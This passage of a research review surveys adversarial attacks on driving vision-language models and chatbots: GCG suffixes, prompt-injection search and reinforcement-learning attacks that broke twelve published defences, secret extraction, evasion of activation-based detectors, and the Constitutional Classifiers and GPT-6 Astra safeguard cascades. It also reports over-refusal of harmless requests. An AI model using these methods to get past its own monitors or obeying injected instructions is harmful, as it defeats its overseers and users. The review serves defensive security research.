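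| CloudTrack | 0% → 91.0% | 15.0% → 66.5% |

InternVL, the smaller model, gave the dangerous driving answer in a third of cases without any attack, so the signs themselves had a modest effect on it. GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes without an attack but followed the signs more often, which the researchers attribute to its better reading. This is a counterexample to the hope that more capable models will be more robust, because the attack depends on the model's ability to read. Both models date from 2024, and later ones may be better at distinguishing a sign from an instruction.

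Most of these tests used images or a simulator. The researchers also printed signs and placed them in front of a small robot car whose model chose between commands such as continuing and stopping. The highest success rate they report is at least 87%. This shows that the attack can work with printed signs and a real camera, but a small robot is very different from a commercial car. The DriveLM test measured the model's decision, not whether a complete vehicle would have hit anyone. A separate obstacle detector with control over the brakes could still have detected the pedestrians.

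Such a detector would not solve every case, because it cannot determine which car a drone should follow. A driving model also cannot ignore all text, since it has to obey stop signs, diversion notices and perhaps a police officer's handwritten sign. Like an AI assistant that reads email, it has to determine who has the authority to give an instruction.

### Interference on public roads

The best-known deliberate interference with robotaxis used ordinary traffic cones. In the summer of 2023, activists in San Francisco placed them on the bonnets of Cruise and Waymo cars to protest against the spread of driverless taxis. The cars stopped and did not move until somebody removed the cone.

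These cones count as adversarial inputs, although the protesters needed no access to the software and no optimisation. The cones had much the same effect as the simulated attack of 2019 that left a car stuck at a junction. Stopping is usually the safest response to an object on the bonnet, but it also lets people block a road by putting a cone on a car.

The experiments on LiDAR spoofing, sensor fusion and command hijacking described here took place in simulators, in laboratories or on closed sites, and none of the studies documents an optimised attack on a vehicle in public traffic. Attempts may still have gone unreported, particularly as a failure caused by an invisible laser could look like an ordinary sensor fault. Sato and colleagues see no major technical obstacle to using their device on a public road, although they call it costly.

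Someone who only wants to stop a robotaxi can use a traffic cone, and so has little reason to buy such equipment. The optimised attacks are more useful to an attacker who wants to cause a collision or act unnoticed from a distance. A car that stops whenever its sensors disagree would be better protected against that attacker, but easier for protesters to immobilise.

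## Language models and twelve retested defences

People found the first chatbot jailbreaks by trial and error, without special equipment. Researchers also tried to automate the search with the gradient methods that had broken image classifiers, but for years these methods worked poorly on text.

### Why text is harder to optimise than pixels

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, and converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding. The gradient shows how to change an embedding to help the attacker, but the attacker can only enter text, and usually no token matches the changed embedding. An image attacker can change a pixel by one brightness step and expect the gradient to stay roughly right. In text, the smallest change replaces a whole token, and the gradient may be quite wrong for a change that large, so attackers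 can use it only to choose which replacements to try.

An attacker cannot try every possible string. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, a typical size in 2023, there are about 10^90 different strings of 20 tokens. Even testing every single-token replacement in one such string would take 640,000 runs of the model.

Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, found a method that worked despite this. They added a suffix s to a harmful request x and searched for the suffix that made the model most likely to begin its answer with a chosen opening y, which agrees to help and repeats the request:

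max over s of p(y₁ | x, s) × p(y₂ | x, s, y₁) × … × p(yₖ | x, s, y₁, …, yₖ₋₁)

Each factor is the probability the model assigns to one token of the opening, given everything before it. The attack targets only the opening because a model that has started to comply tends to continue. A complete harmful answer would be a poor target, since many answers would serve the attacker and any particular one may be unlikely. Targeting only the first word would not be enough, because a suffix could change the subject and get the model to agree to something harmless.

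Their algorithm, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), uses the gradient to list promising replacement tokens for each position in the suffix. It then runs the model on a random sample of them, keeps the best, and repeats. To make one suffix work for many requests and models, Zou and colleagues summed the objective over all of them. With suffixes optimised on small open models, they reported success rates of up to 84% on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and 66% on Google's PaLM-2, but only 2.1% on Claude. Developers have since replaced all these models.

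In *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023) put the GCG attack's budget at 513,000 model evaluations and estimated that such attacks need 100,000 to a million times as much computation as attacks on images. This made simple defences look surprisingly good. GCG suffixes read like gibberish, so a filter that measured how improbable a text was caught practically all of them. Jain and colleagues then gave the attacker full knowledge of the filter and added fluency to the objective, but the optimiser could not produce suffixes that were both fluent and effective. The filter also flagged nearly one in ten ordinary requests, too many for a product.

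Jain and colleagues left open whether filters are stronger in text than in vision or whether the optimisers were just weak. Later attacks suggest the optimisers were weak. BEAST, which builds a suffix token by token from likely continuations, got past a similar filter in a small check by Howe, McKenzie and colleagues in *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (2024). An attacker can also have another language model write the attack in ordinary prose, without using gradients.

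### Four ways to search for an attack

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025), in *The Attacker Moves Second*, used stronger attacks to retest twelve published defences, some against jailbreaks and some against prompt injection. The team included researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences, although most of the original papers had reported success rates near zero.

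The team distinguished three levels of access. An attacker may have the weights and gradients, may see the probabilities the model assigns to possible next tokens, or may see only the text it produces. All of their attacks repeat the same loop of proposing candidates, scoring them, selecting the best and updating the search, but they propose candidates in different ways:

- The gradient attack was GCG. The team considered such methods unreliable for text and used it against only one defence.
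- The reinforcement learning attack trained a language model to write attacks. In each session, the attacker model made five attempts and saw the defended system's response and a score after each one. It ran 32 sessions per test case, and the results updated its weights.
- The search attack kept a varied pool of candidates. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote the promising ones, and a second model graded the results from 1 to 10. The search stopped after 800 queries to the target.
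- The human attack was an online competition with more than 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. Participants could watch the agent's actions as it processed their text.

The reinforcement learning attacker often performed poorly at first. Against one defence, its first attempts all failed, then a few partly worked, and it refined those into a reliable attack within a few rounds of training. Stopping the evaluation early would have made the defence look robust.

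### What happened to each kind of defence

Three of the defences rely on prompting, which means adding instructions to the model's input. Spotlighting uses markers to separate trusted from untrusted text, and Prompt Sandwiching repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. The search attack succeeded against both in at least 95% of cases on most models. One common technique presented the attacker's task as a step the agent had to complete before it could finish the user's task. Repeating the user's request does little to prevent this, because the agent appears to be carrying out that request. The third defence, RPO, uses an automatically optimised instruction to prevent jailbreaks. The reinforcement learning attack succeeded against it 98% of the time, and GCG 96%.

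Training the model on examples of attacks did no better. Reinforcement learning attacks succeeded in 100% of the cases tested against Circuit Breakers, a defence against jailbreaks, and StruQ, a defence against prompt injection. Most of these attacks imitated the system's own instructions. MetaSecAlign's developers had reported a 2% success rate for a fixed set of attacks, but the search attack reached 96%. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) reports that Schwinn and Geisler separately reached 100% against Circuit Breakers after making only three changes to an attack from the original evaluation.

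Nasr and colleagues compare these defences to early image defences that trained models on a fixed set of weak attacks. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues instead generates new attacks against the current model throughout training.

Filtering defences use a separate model to flag suspicious text. The search attack succeeded in 90% or more of cases against three of the four filters and in 71% against the fourth, PIGuard. Many of the successful injections looked like routine office notices, so a filter that flagged them would also flag many genuine messages.

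The last two defences depend on a secret. Data Sentinel tells a detector model to repeat a secret key and ignore the incoming text, and treats the text as an attack if the model fails. Reinforcement learning produced text that let the detector repeat the key but still redirected the main model to a different task. MELON runs an agent twice, first with the user's request and then with a harmless request to summarise. If the agent takes the same action in both runs, the instruction probably came from the document rather than the user. On Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, the search attack beat MELON in 76% of cases without using any knowledge of its design. An attacker who knew the design reached 95% by writing instructions that took effect only in the run with the user's request.

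The table shows search results on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office tasks for agents. Success is the share of test cases in which the agent carried out the injected task.

| Added defence | Ordinary tasks completed, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Fixed attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 30% | 100% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 75% | 28% | 99% | 47% |
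| Prompt Sandwiching | 73% | 21% | 95% | 69% |
| Protect AI (filter) | 39% | 15% | 90% | 81% |
| PIGuard (filter) | 39% | 0% | 71% | 49% |
| PromptGuard (filter) | 72% | 26% | 94% | 75% |
| Model Armor (filter) | 59% | 28% | 90% | 56% |
| MELON | 58% | 0% | 89% | 71% |

PIGuard held up best on Gemini, but with it the agent completed only about half as many ordinary tasks. GPT-5 Mini was clearly harder to attack than Gemini. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger attack budget would overcome this, but they did not test it.

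They also conclude that prompting defences add no robustness. That fits the Gemini results, but Spotlighting cut the attack success rate on GPT-5 Mini from 75% to 47%, a large difference for about 80 test cases. The competition did not confirm this benefit. In the one scenario that tested Spotlighting, the share of successful submissions was higher with the defence in four of six model set-ups, including one of the two with GPT-5 Mini.

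### What the original tests left out

The results for GPT-5 Mini show the main flaw in the original evaluations. Without any added defence, the model resisted the fixed attack in every case, but the search attack succeeded in 75% of cases. A researcher could therefore have added a useless defence to this model, tested it on the fixed attack and reported perfect protection.

Many of the earlier evaluations used fixed sets of published attacks that had worked on older models. Others ran a general-purpose optimiser such as GCG with little compute and did not adapt it to the defence. Athalye and colleagues had exposed much the same weakness in image defences that relied on gradient masking. Nasr and colleagues consider evaluation practice for language models even worse than it was in image research a decade earlier.

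Most evaluations also left out human attackers. In vision, a short program finds better attacks than any person could, but this is not yet true of text. Human participants and the search attack both attempted 29 scenarios. The search succeeded in 69% of them, and the humans together succeeded in all of them. This comparison favours the humans, since hundreds of people competed against a single run of the search. Three people tried all 29 scenarios. The best of them succeeded in 75%, and the other two did worse than the search.

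The competition results also depend heavily on which success rate is used. Only 0.2% to 0.3% of submissions succeeded against Prompt Sandwiching on GPT-5 Mini, but the defence looks weaker when success is counted by scenario. The rate per submission is also hard to interpret because many participants were inexperienced, while the scoring encouraged successful ones to resubmit shorter versions of their attacks.

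Automated judges are another source of error. When the reinforcement learning attacker could choose the phrase that StruQ's model had to produce, it learned to repeat the phrase many times. The repetition raised its score by exploiting language models' tendency to copy, so the higher score was little evidence about the defence. Nasr and colleagues therefore checked the successful attacks by hand.

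### Cost, layers and partial protection

Nasr and colleagues did not limit the attackers' computing power. A defence that fails this test might still stop most real attackers, who have less money and patience. The researchers reply that they wanted to know whether the defences work, and that security research normally assumes a capable attacker who knows the design. They accept that a defence can rely on attacks needing too much computation, as encryption does. But no existing computer can break good encryption, so it is a much higher barrier than a defence that can be broken in a few days on rented chips.

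Their own figures further weaken the cost objection. On Gemini, the median successful search took 13 queries without a defence and 46 with PIGuard, the highest median for any defence on that model. On GPT-5 Mini, the highest median was 110, with MELON. These medians exclude failed searches, so they understate the number of queries needed, but an attacker could easily afford several hundred.

A better objection is that the search attack saw the target's responses and, for the filters, the detector's confidence score, while someone who hides an instruction in a web page may never learn what the agent did with it. That attacker would have to practise on a copy of the system, which is easy for an open filter but harder for a private one. The reported rates are therefore probably too high for attackers who have no copy to practise on.

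Jain and colleagues had argued in 2023 that a defence is valuable if it greatly increases the computation an attack needs. They regarded robustness against an attacker with full access as an aspiration, since anyone who has a model's weights can remove its safety training. They also pointed to an image defence that cleans pictures with a generative model, which nobody had broken, apparently only because an attack took too much computation. The argument is sound where an attack does need that much computation. It also applies to some extent to an online service that can limit queries and close accounts, though less once people share a working attack. Nasr and colleagues themselves recommend filters as a limited component of a larger system, because filters stop unsophisticated attackers.

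The retest mostly examined defences one at a time, whereas companies usually combine several. An attacker can still look for one input that defeats them all, as with cameras and LiDAR. Nasr and colleagues report that their attacks also worked against combined defences, and one comparison supports this. PIGuard let through 61% of search attacks on Llama 3.3 and 64% on MetaSecAlign, the same model with extra training against injection. Adding that training to PIGuard had no measurable effect, but this is one pair of defences, and neither was strong on its own.

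The twelve defences did not include Constitutional Classifiers, the filters that Anthropic trains to guard its chatbot. Nasr and colleagues also left out designs in which an agent commits to its plan before reading any untrusted text, because most of their attacks could not succeed against such designs. They point out that these designs can handle only some tasks.

### Does a larger model help?

Most of the team that compared how fast robustness and ability grow in language models worked at FAR.AI, the nonprofit that proposed the comparison. Howe and colleagues fine-tuned models from two open families, Pythia and Qwen2.5, to sort text into two categories, such as spam and genuine email. The Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters (weights). Attacks on this task have a clear definition of success, which is changing a correct answer to a wrong one, and even the smallest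 models can do the task well.

For models not trained against attacks, greater size improved robustness only on some tasks. When the models judged film reviews, GCG attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest Pythia model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, a model more than 50 times larger than another was easier to attack, and on a task that compared the lengths of two words, size made no difference. Among Qwen models that had received safety training, larger ones refused harmful requests more reliably under attack.

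Adversarial training worked well against GCG, the attack used in training. On several tasks, five rounds cut GCG's success rate from above 90% to below 20%, and further rounds brought it below 5% for models of every size. Larger models needed fewer examples but more computation. The training also protected against BEAST, a weaker attack.

Howe and colleagues then moved the adversarial tokens, which had been at the end of the text during training. When the tokens were nine-tenths of the way through, the large models kept most of their robustness and the small ones kept much less. With the tokens at the beginning, no model was reliably protected. Moving the tokens is a very small change for an attacker, so these results weaken the hope that training on known attacks will protect against unknown ones.

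To compare the two sides, Howe and colleagues measured how much computation A an attacker needs for a 2% success rate after a defender has spent D on adversarial training. For a model of a given size, the results roughly follow

A = c · D^k, with k below 1

If k were 0.5, a defender who quadrupled their compute would force the attacker only to double theirs. Attackers therefore gain ground when both sides double their compute. The constant c was higher for larger models, so each unit of defence compute gave more protection. Howe and colleagues suggest that defenders could eventually gain the advantage if developers keep increasing both model size and adversarial training. This suggestion extrapolates from small classifiers and assumes that the defender knows what kind of attack to expect.

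### Does more reasoning help?

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and developers can let them do this for longer. In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether longer reasoning makes OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini harder to attack. They did not train the models against the attacks.

In one group of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage, which the attacker used to try to make the model give a particular wrong answer. For a fixed amount of attacker effort, the attacker's success rate fell towards zero as the model's reasoning time increased. Occasionally the rate rose first, for example when the attacker wanted the correct answer multiplied by seven, because a model with very little reasoning time could not work out what the attacker wanted.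 More reasoning also helped against instructions hidden in web pages and against a collection of known jailbreaks.

When an attacking program could freely rewrite a harmful request, it succeeded within a few attempts however long the model reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the model's rules rather than a lack of robustness. The program often removed the harmful intent and asked for general information, which the rules arguably allowed the model to give. They argue that longer reasoning helps a model apply its rules but does not improve the rules themselves. This explanation is plausible, but real attackers can exploit ambiguous rules too.

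Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview without knowing which of five reasoning levels it was using. They needed an average of 11 attempts per success at the lowest level, about 16 at the middle three, and 22.6 at the highest. Prompts that had succeeded at other levels worked 36% of the time at the lowest level and 19% at the highest. Going from the lowest level to the highest roughly doubled the number of attempts needed, which is useful but a much weaker effect than in arithmetic, where attack success rates were near zero. Attackers can also try to make a model reason less. One such prompt worked well against o1-mini, although a developer could watch for unusually short reasoning.

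*Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?* (Wu, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) found a similar pattern in twelve open models. Raising the limit on reasoning from 100 to 16,000 tokens increased the share of injected instructions that QwQ-32B ignored from about 35% to 75%, and the share of attempts to extract a secret that it resisted from about 60% to 80%. Refusals of harmful requests barely changed. The attacks came from fixed collections, so these results have the same weakness as the evaluations that Nasr and colleagues criticised.

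The benefit disappears if the attacker can read the reasoning. If each token has a chance p of revealing something harmful, the chance that at least one of L tokens does so is

1 − (1 − p)^L

With p at 0.01%, this probability is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. In the experiments, the share of cases in which R1-Qwen-14B's reasoning stayed free of the injected task fell from about 90% to below 20% as the limit rose. This matters a great deal if the reasoning contains a password, but less if the model only mentions an injected instruction before rejecting it. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that the practical risk depends on what the attacker wants.

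The competition run by Nasr and colleagues is a tougher test because participants adapted their attacks. They attacked Gemini 2.5 Flash without an added defence in five scenarios, both with and without extended reasoning. Reasoning lowered the share of successful submissions in two scenarios and raised it in three, in one case from 2.9% to 12.8%. These rates are noisy for the reasons given earlier, but they do not suggest that reasoning reliably helps.

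*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) hypothesises that extra reasoning helps more when the attacked input resembles the training data, so models that are already robust gain the most. This could explain the mixed results. Consistent with the hypothesis, less robust models also benefited when attacks were weaker and so stayed closer to ordinary data. If the hypothesis is right, extra reasoning can supplement adversarial training but cannot replace it.

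Newer models are still vulnerable. In *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026), an adaptive attacker extracted every secret hidden in the instructions of Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, all with their default safety settings. The attacker succeeded within ten rounds against Gemini and GPT-5.4 but took longer with Claude.

### Defences published in 2026

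The same study tested nine defence set-ups with more than 20,000 attacks. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually failed. The only one that did not fail was a filter in ordinary application code, which checked each response before the user saw it and let no secrets through in 15,000 attacks. The secrets an application has to protect are known in advance, so checking a response for them is much easier than deciding whether an answer about chemistry is dangerous.

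Several other recent defences monitor a model's internal signals instead of its text. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) showed in *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* that earlier defences of this kind are fragile. HiddenDetect, for example, compares these signals with a pattern typical of refusals. An attacker who knew this added a penalty for resembling the pattern. On the model Vicuna, the attack both produced a harmful answer and escaped detection in 90% of cases.

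Their own detector, MTK, measures how close a prompt is to harmless prompts at every layer of the network. A jailbreak tends to start near harmful requests and drift towards harmless ones as it passes through the layers. Under adaptive attack, MTK still caught 85% of jailbreaks on Vicuna, far more than HiddenDetect did, but a user who can keep trying needs only one success. If each attempt has an independent 15% chance of evading the detector, the chance that at least one of five does so is 56%, though that attempt would also have to get a harmful answer out of the model. Another limitation is that Vicuna is a small model from 2023.

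*Revisiting JBShield* likewise breaks an earlier detector and proposes a replacement. *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) instead combines a measured defence with a proven limit on what injected text can authorise. None of its adaptive attackers authorised an action in 12 attempts. That small sample alone is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 22%, so the claim depends mainly on the proof.

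The teams that built MTK, *Composable Trust* and the replacement for JBShield ran the adaptive tests of those defences themselves. It is unclear whether any defence published in 2026 has survived an adaptive attack by outsiders, and a developer's own test is weak evidence even when it is adaptive. Data Sentinel's developers had also reported that it missed almost none of their adaptive attacks.

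## Classifiers that guard a deployed chatbot

A company can back up a chatbot's own refusals with a classifier, a second model that reads users' prompts and the chatbot's answers and blocks whatever it scores as dangerous. The best-documented example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers. The versions described here cover only chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) aimed to stop universal jailbreaks, which work on nearly every question, rather than every harmful answer. They argued that someone without scientific training cannot tell a correct answer from a wrong one and needs detailed help with many separate steps. A single leaked answer is of little use to such a person, but a universal jailbreak effectively removes the chatbot's safeguards.

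### From written rules to a filter

The "constitution" is a list of rules in ordinary language that describe permitted and forbidden content. For chemical weapons, the rules permit explanations of school chemistry and forbid help with obtaining or purifying restricted chemicals. Without the permitted categories, the classifier would block too many harmless requests.

Anthropic turns the rules into training data in four steps:

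1. A language model without refusal training writes questions in every category, then answers them.
2. Software translates, rewords and disguises these examples, in some cases with known jailbreak techniques, while each example keeps its label.
3. A language model invents further attacks from descriptions of existing ones.
4. The developers add a large pool of harmless questions and answers.

If a new danger appears, Anthropic can change the rules and generate new data without waiting for real attacks to accumulate.

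The 2025 system had two classifiers. One read the whole prompt. The other scored the answer after every token, because a chatbot displays its answer while writing it and cannot take words back. Each score p estimates how likely the complete answer is to be harmful, and the system cuts the answer off at token t if

max(p₁, p₂, …, pₜ) > threshold

A lower threshold catches more attacks but also interrupts more harmless answers. Long answers are especially likely to be interrupted, because one mistaken high score among a thousand tokens is enough to stop them.

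### The tests of 2025

Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that got it to answer ten questions about weapons. About 183 people actively took part. The researchers' best estimate is that they spent 4,720 hours in total, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. An automated grader compared each answer with those of an unguarded model and counted it as a success if it was at least half as detailed.

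None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions. Nine contained answers to more than six, but none contained answers to more than five when the grader required the full detail an unguarded model would give. One report at first seemed to succeed completely because a software error let through up to 128 more tokens after the classifier had flagged the answer.

The prototype refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, which is far too much for a product. The result also applies only to individual reports. Four reports answered even the hardest question at the half-detail standard, so someone who pooled all the reports could have answered all ten questions. However, many high-scoring answers were padded with loosely related material or addressed a weaker version of the question, and Sharma and colleagues believe these answers were much less useful than their scores suggest.

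The study's figures for cost and refusals come from a later version that covered only chemical weapons. That version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations in a sample of 5,000 real ones, and added 23.7% to the cost of running the chatbot. It faced automated attacks instead of a new round of human testing, and reduced the jailbreak success rate from 86% to 4.4%, according to Anthropic's *Next generation constitutional classifiers*. The evidence that the classifiers could withstand determined people therefore comes from a different system than the evidence that they were practical.

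### Reading the answer together with the prompt

Further tests showed that attackers could get past the old pair of classifiers by making the prompt and the answer each look harmless on its own. Such attacks also make the chatbot less capable. Claude Opus 4's accuracy on difficult science questions fell from 74.2% to 32.3% under one attack and to 49% under another. This difference suggests that attackers could find others that reduce the chatbot's capability less.

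Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, replaced the pair with an exchange classifier, which scores the answer as the chatbot writes it, in the context of the prompt. A coded answer may look harmless by itself, but the prompt that set up the code often reveals what it means. The new classifier took 50% more compute to run than the old pair because a larger model now processed every answer.

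### Sending only suspicious exchanges to the expensive classifier

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so Cunningham and colleagues added a first classifier that checks every exchange and passes only the suspicious ones to a second. The first stage used about a third as much compute as the second and passed on about 10% of traffic. The whole system used 5.4 times less compute than the single exchange classifier. Its second-stage classifier was newer and more efficient, and would have cut compute threefold by itself, so the two-stage design contributed less than a factor of two.

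A cascade like this creates an extra way to escape. An attack on the old system had to get past both classifiers, but here it needs to get past only one of the two stages:

chance of blocking = P(first stage passes it on) × P(second stage flags it, given that it arrives)

If the first stage sends 98% of attacks to the second, and the second flags 95% of those, the system blocks 93% of attacks, slightly less than the second stage would block alone. The first stage therefore needs a low flagging threshold, which is acceptable because its false positives use some computing power but do not interrupt the user.

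### Using the chatbot's own activations

The final version replaces the first stage with a linear probe. While a language model processes text, it produces long lists of numbers called activations. The probe is a linear classifier that takes these activations as its input:

zₜ = w · aₜ + b

Here aₜ contains the activations from all the model's layers at token t, and training sets the weights w and the constant b. The chatbot has to compute the activations anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. In an example based on the open model Gemma 3, a probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a small separate classifier.

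Training the probe is difficult because each label applies to a whole exchange, and a harmful answer may begin with harmless text. If two exchanges begin with the same words and only one turns harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% score for the shared opening. Cunningham and colleagues instead average the score over 16 tokens, which gives z̄ₜ, and weight each position's contribution to the loss in proportion to exp(z̄ₜ). A position with a score of +4 counts about 3,000 times as much as one with −4, so the probe can treat the opening as harmless without adding much to the loss. A confident false alarm in a harmless exchange, however, adds a lot.

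If the probe's score exceeds a threshold, a separate classifier examines the exchange, and the system combines the two scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Combining the probe and the classifier helps because they tend to make different mistakes. In tests on about 7,000 recorded exchanges from human attackers, the combination did better than either alone and better than two classifiers together. However, those attackers were not trying to beat the probe. Earlier detectors that read a model's internal signals failed once attackers could use those signals to compute their attacks. Users of a closed chatbot cannot access the signals, so the probe has some protection, which it would lose if the model's weights leaked.

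### Cost and refusals

Cunningham and colleagues ran the final version on live traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 throughout December 2025. It flagged 0.05% of queries. The probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the next stage, roughly 110 times as much as the system flagged. The table compares the four designs.

| System | Cost, old pair = 100 | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|
| Old pair of classifiers | 100 | 0.073% |
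| Single exchange classifier | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage system | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Final system with probe | 3.5 | 0.050% |

The final system uses about 40 times less compute than the single exchange classifier and about 29 times less than the old pair of classifiers.

The drop in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare their system's 0.05% refusal rate with the 0.38% reported in 2025, but when they rebuilt the earlier pair of classifiers, its refusal rate was only 0.073%. Their final system also refuses slightly more than either intermediate design.

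Even at a low flag rate, most flags can be mistakes. Suppose one query in 100,000 is a real attempt to get help with a weapon and the system catches all of them. At a flag rate of 0.05%, it would flag 50 queries per 100,000, and 49 of those would be harmless. This is tolerable for most users, but chemists and biologists probably receive a large share of the mistaken flags because their questions are closest to the forbidden ones. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in refusals on chemistry questions.

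### How strong the robustness evidence is

In the newer tests, a jailbreak counted as a serious failure if it got the model to answer at least six of eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model. The old pair of classifiers had 13 such failures in 695,000 queries and the exchange classifier had 2 in 226,000, so the failure rate per query fell by more than half.

Counts this small depend heavily on luck. If failures occur independently at a constant rate, their number follows a Poisson distribution, which gives a range of underlying rates compatible with each count. The 95% interval for the expected count is 6.9 to 22.2 when 13 failures are observed, and 0.24 to 7.2 when 2 are observed. Dividing these limits by the number of queries gives the ranges in the table.

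| System | Serious failures | Queries | Failures per million | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pair | 13 | 695,000 | 18.7 | 10.0–32.0 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 8.8 | 1.1–32.0 |
| Two-stage system | 5 | 569,000 | 8.8 | 2.9–20.5 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 5.1 | 0.1–28.1 |

All four intervals overlap, and the exchange classifier's contains the old pair's. Two rates can still differ when their intervals overlap, so a direct comparison is more informative. If the old pair and the exchange classifier were equally robust, a result at least this favourable to the exchange classifier would occur about 25% of the time. For the final system against the old pair, the figure is about 15%. Together, the three newer systems had 8 failures in 993,000 queries, and a result that good would occur by chance about 4.5% of the time. The new designs as a group are therefore probably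 better than the old pair, but there is not enough data to rank them.

Even these calculations are generous, because the queries were not independent. The final test involved about 1,736 hours of work and 198,000 attempts, or nearly two a minute, so many attempts were probably small variations on one idea. Between tests, the guarded Claude model also changed, the top prize rose to $35,000 and the researchers replaced four of the eight questions.

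In the final test, no jailbreak got the model to answer all eight questions with even half the detail of an unguarded model. But a universal jailbreak only has to work on most of the questions, and the one behind the single serious failure got answers to at least six, so it arguably qualifies.

A system can survive the bounty programme and still have universal jailbreaks. Like the final system, the two-stage system went through the programme without anyone finding a jailbreak that answered every question in detail, and it faced nearly three times as many queries. But Cunningham and colleagues note that experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for it, using automated tools and substantial effort. They report no comparable expert attack on the final system. The final system may well be harder to break, but the bounty results alone cannot establish this.

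### Jailbreak resistance in 2026

OpenAI now uses a similar design. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fast first stage that identifies the topic of a conversation and passes biological, chemical and cybersecurity content to a slower reasoning model. In higher-risk settings, classifiers on the chatbot's activations can also pause an answer while the reasoning model checks it.

The model itself has become much better at refusing known attacks. With the production classifiers switched off, Astra refused 98.2% of a fixed set of jailbreaks for severe biological harm, compared with 10.3% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. For cybersecurity attacks, the refusal rate rose from 59% to 91.5%. OpenAI chose prompts that had been effective against earlier models, which exaggerates the improvement. Half of the prompts came from an attacking program that was not used in Astra's training, so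 Astra has probably not just memorised the attacks it was trained on.

Four private red-teaming companies also attacked Astra with its safeguards on. Unlike ordinary users, they could see which stage had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that extracted forbidden help while leaving the model capable enough for that help to be useful. OpenAI's own automated search had access to the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, and one measured part of the effort used about 200,000 GPU-hours. It found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and OpenAI then added countermeasures against them. As with the two-stage system, testers with more resources found what others had missed. OpenAI considers it likely that some universal jailbreaks exist for any model of this kind and aims to make them expensive to find.

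SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies catastrophic biological risks, found that the safeguarded version of Astra refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse, compared with 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol. But it also refused 4.7% of harmless requests, compared with 1% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

Outside tests of Claude models also point to steady improvement. 0DIN's *One jailbreak made headlines. We already had 11* reports 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Claude Fable 5. The last figure is a minimum because Anthropic suspended access in June 2026, before 0DIN had finished testing. 0DIN promotes its own scanning tool, so it has an interest in such results. The totals do not separate the effect of classifiers from that of better refusal training.

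Anthropic uses classifiers alongside offline monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty and a rapid-response process, according to a risk report it published in February 2026. These other measures let the company find and fix a jailbreak after someone has started using it.

### Why a narrow domain makes the task easier

A classifier for weapons has to recognise a small set of topics that few people need to discuss in detail. Its developers can write down most of what it should block, generate examples and set a cautious threshold without disturbing many users. A classifier for all harmful content would have to classify crime novels, medical questions and political arguments, where the boundary between harmful and harmless is much less clear.

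The 2025 study contains some evidence that widening a classifier's domain increases false positives. The version that covered only chemical weapons increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points. When Sharma and colleagues applied the same method to all four kinds of weapon, the false-positive rate was about 1.74%. The two figures may also reflect different thresholds, so they do not show exactly how much of the difference came from widening the domain.

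The attacker's task is also harder in this domain. Making a weapon takes many steps, and each needs an accurate answer. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with an attacker who has a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step. For ten independent steps, the chance of getting all ten is

0.6¹⁰ ≈ 0.6%

This is too optimistic for the defender if the attacker can retry failed steps or combine several people's jailbreaks, as the pooled reports suggest. Even so, a filter that leaks some answers can prevent most of the harm. That would not be true of a chatbot guarding a single password, since one leak would reveal it. Theoretical work also suggests that a filter using much less computation than the model it guards cannot catch everything.

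Harmful requests are harder to separate from legitimate ones in cybersecurity, because defenders and attackers ask for many of the same things. A company may need a working exploit to confirm that a flaw in its own software is real. In OpenAI's tests, Astra completed 2.4% of such tasks with its default safeguards and 92% with the more permissive settings that OpenAI gives to vetted defenders. Before the release, OpenAI warned that the safeguards might flag legitimate work as misuse (Axios, *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools*, 2026).

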